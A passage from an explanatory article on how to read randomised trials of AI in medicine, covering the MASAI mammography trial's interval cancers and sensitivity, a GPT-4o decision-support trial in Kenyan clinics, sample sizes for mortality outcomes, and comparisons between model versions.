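If every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 75 fewer interval cancers than the other group. It had 11 fewer. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, and total cancers differed by 2.3 standard errors, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later or not at all. The next screening rounds could help to separate these possibilities. If AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the other group's total should gradually catch up, whereas overdiagnosis would leave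 a lasting gap.

The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is the less likely explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. An invasive cancer has grown into the surrounding tissue, so it is more likely to become dangerous than one that hasn't. This is reasonable evidence, but the panel is inferring from the cancers' appearance what would have happened without treatment, which nobody observed.

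The same numbers make one of the trial's best-known findings less impressive. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches,

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 339/(339 + 93), or 78.5%. Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one.

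Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds with AI. For example, there were 38 larger tumours with AI and 48 without it. The difference favours AI, but if AI had no effect, chance would divide 86 tumours at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

### How long would deaths take to count?

The interval-cancer result appeared almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. A result on deaths would take longer, because women who die of a breast cancer found at screening usually die years after the diagnosis.

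As a rough illustration, suppose that 10% of the women with cancer in the standard group die of it within ten years, or about 36 women out of 52,872. If AI prevented a fifth of these deaths, researchers would need about 520,000 women in each group, followed for ten years, to detect the benefit. If they counted every death, as in CAST, they would not have to decide which were due to breast cancer, but most deaths among women in their fifties and sixties have other causes. If 4% of the women die from any cause within ten years, detecting the same benefit would take more than 30 million women in each group.

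An outcome that needs no expert to grade it can therefore still be useless in practice if it is too rare to count during a trial. In Taiwan, deaths were common enough to count within 90 days because the patients were already in hospital. Screening trials have to use an outcome that depends less on judgment than a radiologist's opinion does but can be counted sooner than deaths.

### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

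A trial in Kenya shows how much expert grades and patient outcomes can differ. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 16 clinics where patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no doctor to consult. They randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The tool read the notes as an officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem.

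Six family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Judged by expert grades alone, the tool would have been a clear success.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

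The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, which is reason for some suspicion. But randomising 103 officers leaves much more to chance than randomising 9,347 patients would. At one clinic 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did. If the officers with the tool happened to work at clinics where treatment failed more often, a benefit would not show in the raw numbers. The adjustment is therefore sensible, but WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives only the 23% decrease, so readers can't tell that more patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it.

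The grades and outcomes don't necessarily contradict each other. The officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement in grades may reflect better notes rather than better care. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues chose its size on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Deaths and hospital admissions, which take less judgment to identify, came to 14 with the tool and 17 without. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

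Fourteen days may also be too short to detect some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The benefit to that child might not appear for years, so the trial would have missed it. One case can't show how often this happens.

### Testing a doctor with a tool

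In these trials a clinician always made the final decision, whereas AlphaGo chose its own moves against Lee Sedol and a person only placed the stones. The trials compare clinicians who have an AI tool with clinicians who don't, much like a match between a grandmaster who can consult an engine and one who can't.

If doctors do better with a tool's help, the tool has given them useful information, but this doesn't show that it is a better doctor than they are. An alarm that only detects a stopped heart could save lives, even though it can't do the rest of a doctor's job. The Taiwanese result supports the claim that doctors with alerts do better than doctors without them, but it doesn't show what would happen if the network decided who went to intensive care.

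A trial that finds no benefit is just as hard to interpret, because good advice has no effect if people ignore it. In Kenya, the physicians reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The trial measured the effect of having the tool under these conditions, which a clinic needs to know before buying it, but the result is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

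Comparing only the patients for whom people followed the AI's advice with the whole control group brings back the confounding that randomisation removed. A trial in England used AI to choose patients for tests for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, doctors diagnosed it or a related problem in 5.63% of the high-risk patients in the AI group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who had the tests, the figure was 9.41%, but chance didn't decide who turned up for testing, so these patients may have differed from the control group in ways that affected the result.

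MASAI comes closer to testing AI against experts, because for most women the program replaced a second radiologist. One radiologist with AI did about as well as two without it. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tests cases where AI and radiologists disagree. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how AI scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared. The researchers invited women with the top 6.9% of scores to join the trial and randomly chose which of those who agreed would have an MRI scan. The scan can reveal a cancer that would otherwise go unrecorded, and it is much easier to justify than a biopsy. The main outcome, advanced breast cancer within 27 months, takes time to measure, so the researchers first reported how many cancers the scans had found.

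### Results for models already replaced

A trial tests one version of a program, and developers may replace it before the results are published. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), although other companies' software could still use it then. *Nature Medicine* accepted the Kenyan paper four months later. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. That is reasonable, but officers would still have to act on the better advice, and they fully followed only a fifth of the serious warnings.

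A chess developer can test a new version against the old one within days. Repeating MASAI for a new version of Transpara would take about another five years. Researchers usually compare versions on old mammograms instead. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI had used, with the newer version 2.1 this way.

| Cancers given the highest score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
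| --- | --- | --- |
| Found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The new version was better at detecting cancers that screening had already found, but no better on interval cancers, the ones screening didn't find. If radiologists found the first group without AI's help, as seems likely in these older records, the improvement partly reflects closer agreement with radiologists. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, so nobody knows how much better the new version could have done on them.
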